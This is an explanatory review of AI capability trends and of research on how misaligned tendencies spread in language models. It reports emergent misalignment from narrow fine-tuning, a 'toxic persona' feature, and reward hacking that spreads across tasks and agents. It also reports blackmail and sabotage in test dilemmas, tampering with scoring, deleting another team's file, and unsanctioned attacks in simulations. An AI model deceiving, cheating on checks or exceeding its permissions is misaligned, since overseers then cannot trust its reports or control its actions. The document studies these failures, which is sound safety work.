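METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year.

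That is extremely fast, but progress has sped up in stages rather than in a sudden jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days. Greenblatt also noted that even the much larger training runs of 2025 had not produced any very large jumps.

The choice of scale also affects how sudden a gain in time horizon looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase but takes much more improvement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness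 check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The progress METR measures is not clearly broad either, because its time horizons come largely from software tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models may be less advanced on these tasks but still improving.

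### Mythos and hacking

Claude Mythos Preview made a sudden jump in one area, hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, so a good part of the lead came from later training of the same model.

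The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Epoch could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

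*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise describes the model as a step up in a field already improving rapidly. The jump looks sudden but narrow, even within hacking. Sampling offers a natural explanation, because an attack usually fails if any one step fails. General improvements that make each step slightly more reliable could greatly increase the number of completed attacks while only slightly increasing the number of flaws found.

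### Unfamiliar puzzles

Scores on ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles rose even faster. The best score was under 1% in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

This is a large change in eight months. But there was no earlier trend to compare it with, and scores near zero could have hidden progress. To solve these puzzles, a model has to explore, work out the rules, remember them and plan. If it needs all four, the sampling account predicts that scores will stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

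The breadth of the change is harder to judge. Models also began to learn from practice at Earthborne Rangers that same autumn, and improvement on two separate benchmarks at once suggests that they learned more than a trick for one set of puzzles. But both benchmarks are games in which the player learns by trying things out, so the models may have gained one useful skill rather than a general boost in capability. Developers may also have started training for this kind of task.

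### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a study of the overall pace of capability gains at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main finding was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

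The evidence is difficult for outsiders to assess. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, an anonymous reader, dprkay (2026), replotted the published scores and found that they also fitted a one-off jump with Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump could simply reflect a larger model, whereas we would expect a lasting increase in speed if AI were accelerating research.

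Research by AI could produce broad jumps in a way that none of the three accounts describes. Better models help a company find better training methods, which produce better models. This resembles mutualism, but the feedback runs through the company's research rather than through links between skills inside a model. The feedback could therefore speed up progress in many domains even if practising one skill did not improve the others.

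## The spread of misaligned behaviour

A model's skills are what it is able to do, and its tendencies are what it does in response to ordinary requests. A model that can write a convincing lie, for example, won't necessarily tell one. Tendencies can change without the model gaining new skills. OpenAI's GPT-4o could explain how frauds work long before any experiment led it to recommend one.

None of the works below applies the three theories of intelligence to misbehaviour, so the comparisons with those theories are extrapolations.

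### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad misbehaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but had an educational purpose. The second control is more informative because the model still practised writing flawed code, so that practice can't be the cause of misaligned behaviour elsewhere.

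In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that the effect is not limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned models on these answers, then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

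Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for developers to find.

Misaligned behaviour can also spread through reinforcement learning, without imitation. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. They cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

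The erosion of safety training can't fully explain why narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment, although *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to it. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, all from a few narrow problems, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

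### A character learned in pretraining

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They then steered the model by strengthening or weakening one of these features at a time while it wrote.

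Strengthening the ten features with the largest effects made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening them made the fine-tuned copies behave better. In ordinary text, the feature with the largest effect is active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. A character who gives harmful advice makes the bad training answers more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, and the model also takes on its other behaviour. The written reasoning of one retrained version of o3-mini included a reference to a "bad boy" persona.

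Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

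A model could, in principle, learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify". Reinforcement learning was enough to produce it, although a score for each answer gives a model far less information than a text to imitate. The misaligned character was probably already in the model, so training only had to strengthen it.

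Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe a related idea called the persona selection model, which treats training as a search for the sort of assistant that would have produced the examples. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the odds that a model is playing a malicious assistant start at 1 to 1,000. Asked for ordinary code, a malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by

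0.90/0.05 = 18

After three examples, the odds are 18³/1,000, or almost 6 to 1 in favour of the malicious assistant. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code to show a class, both assistants would write it 90% of the time, so the examples don't change the odds. Real fine-tuning changes a model much more slowly, but the calculation explains why the misbehaviour spreads and why an educational purpose prevents it.

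### One cause or several

A persona that controls many kinds of misbehaviour looks a lot like Spearman's common cause, g. The evidence for the persona is better in one respect, because researchers can turn up a feature in a language model and observe how the model's behaviour changes, whereas nobody can turn up g in a person and observe whether test scores rise.

The way misalignment disappears also fits Spearman's theory. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice, for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. However, the copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. In terms of Spearman's equation, health advice removed most of the general part of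 the misbehaviour and less of the part specific to code.

Mutualism fits these results poorly. A coupling can only speed up growth that is already happening, and the model practised only one kind of bad behaviour, so the others had no growth to speed up. Mutualism also doesn't explain why training on correct answers to health questions should undo the damage done by training on bad code.

But a single cause doesn't explain the detailed results, because it would raise every kind of misbehaviour in the same proportions, whatever the bad training was. When Wang and colleagues tested for a wider range of misbehaviour, the proportions differed with the training. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations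 of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

This is Spearman's problem of pounds and francs: two currencies can't be added into one sum of money if their exchange rate varies. The ten features resemble each other more than random features do, but they are not identical. The results therefore fit either a general tendency with narrower ones below it or, as in the sampling account, a set of bad characters that share some traits. The search that found these features looked for those that most affected answers to the 44 questions, so other kinds of misbehaviour may depend on features it missed.

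The villain stories may explain why these tendencies occur together, whereas psychologists have no comparable candidate explanation for g. Fictional characters who cheat often also lie and threaten people, and a model that learns to predict fiction learns the combination. If the tendencies are correlated because of the text, training on different text should weaken the correlation.

### Cheating that spreads

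Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, for instance by writing a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. Reward hacking matters more in practice than deliberately bad advice because reinforcement learning can reward it by accident.

Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often, and their toxic persona feature became more active. They still scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, so a developer who asked only those questions would have missed these changes.

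A later Anthropic study found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Both studies found that cheating spreads beyond the tasks where the model learned it, but Anthropic's points to wider effects. How far cheating spreads may depend on the model and the kind of cheating.

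Cheating can spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen only an empty record.

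The agents received no training between the two problems, so their underlying skills were the same. Something in the context had changed how they used those skills. They may have inferred that cheating was allowed, but that can't fully explain the change, because most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". A tendency can therefore spread from one task to another in minutes, which none of the three theories predicts for an ability.

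### Alignment training that carries over

If bad behaviour spreads from narrow training, good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The table shows the rates after various kinds of further training.

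| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

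The last row is surprising because the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, while in the tests the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with software tools.

The advice training also carried over further, and the model trained on advice did best overall in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests had reduced misbehaviour in the tests without improving behaviour in the audit. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

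The improvement depended on a final step in preparing the training examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the model was trained on advice on the same subject without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Like the educational purpose in Betley's control, the rewriting kept the task the same but changed what the answers implied about the assistant.

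Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's character directly. They suspected that their model treated a dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI from science fiction. It did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This is some of the best evidence that a model's training text determines which tendencies go together.

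In the latent-factor account, these results would mean that giving reasons changes a common cause, while examples of good behaviour alone mostly change the part specific to one situation. Working memory training in people also seems to change mostly the part specific to the trained task. The sampling account can explain the results too, but only if the shared parts are reasons and values. A developer who judged overlap by how similar two situations look would have chosen the wrong training data.

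Successes like this seem to be the exception. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That doesn't contradict the May results, which came from trying many datasets and reporting the ones that worked. Even the models trained on those datasets gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as if they knew the character well but did not always adopt it.

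Removing bad examples from the training data is not a reliable alternative. Engels and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, studied traits that a Gemini model had learned by imitating another model's answers, including a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For certain small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from training did not remove the trait, but replacing the answers with a different model's did. The trait apparently came from the imitated model's way of writing rather than from recognisably bad answers. Filtering worked much better for facts about biology, and O'Brien and colleagues had warned that tendencies would be harder to filter out.

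Repairs to a single fault transfer better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Because each method targeted one known fault, this result is closer to near transfer than to the broad change that advice training produced.

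### Cheating rates and general capability

If misbehaviour grew out of general capability, the strongest models should cheat most. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the models acted as agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries to reach a goal. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

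| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two models that score highest on Epoch's general index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least. Stronger models may have less reason to cheat because they can do the tasks honestly, or their developers may have trained harder against cheating. The second explanation fits the clustering of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the seven lowest cheating rates. Google's models don't cluster, however, so the developer alone doesn't explain how often a model cheats.

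Safety scores may also have a small positive manifold. Gray Swan has two tests of how often attackers get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Of three models, GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both of these tests and on cheating, GPT-6.2 Sol came second each time, and Gemini 4 Neon came last. Three unrelated rankings of three models would all match one time in 36. But the two weapons tests are so similar that they barely count as separate evidence, and a company that works hard on one kind of safety probably works hard on the others.

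Other tests show that newer, stronger models don't always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when given a hacking test, attacked systems outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The attacks took place in a simulation, with the model's usual safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, was released after GPT-6 Astra, so both findings may be right.

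The rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, and all but one model cheated. The models cheated in 37.1% of their successes. Two earlier audits of hacking tests had reported 0.3% and 3.4%, though they counted cheating somewhat differently. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but made four models cheat more. A figure such as 0.8% therefore applies to the particular situations tested, and different situations could change the ranking.

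How often a model cheats doesn't depend in any simple way on its general capability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have similar general scores, but one cheats about five times as often as the other. Capability still affects how much harm a bad tendency can do.

### What to test after narrow training

If the latent-factor account is right, all kinds of misbehaviour rise together. A developer who suspects bad data in a model's training on a narrow task could then check the model with a small but varied set of questions. Measuring the common cause directly would be better still. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

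Under the sampling account, tests should be more specific. The developer should compare the features that the training strengthened with the features behind each dangerous tendency, predict which tendencies will rise, and test those first. After training that may have rewarded cheating on code, the developer would first test for deception and sabotage of oversight. A low average over many kinds of misbehaviour would offer little reassurance, because one of them could have risen sharply.

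If mutualism is right, a tendency too weak to notice now could help others grow during later training, so the developer should keep testing as training continues rather than test only once. A direct experiment would give the suspect model and an unaffected copy the same small amount of training on a second kind of bad behaviour, then check whether the suspect model picks it up faster. None of the studies above ran this experiment.

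On present evidence, a developer should check the persona features first and then run the tests that the sampling account suggests, because the models that learned to cheat on code passed the general questions. When a tendency rises during reinforcement learning, the developer should then find out what in the training favoured it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring these training pressures.

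Some of the tests must also stay out of training. Otherwise a model can pass them while the problem remains, as happened when Kutasov and colleagues trained on cases like their own tests.
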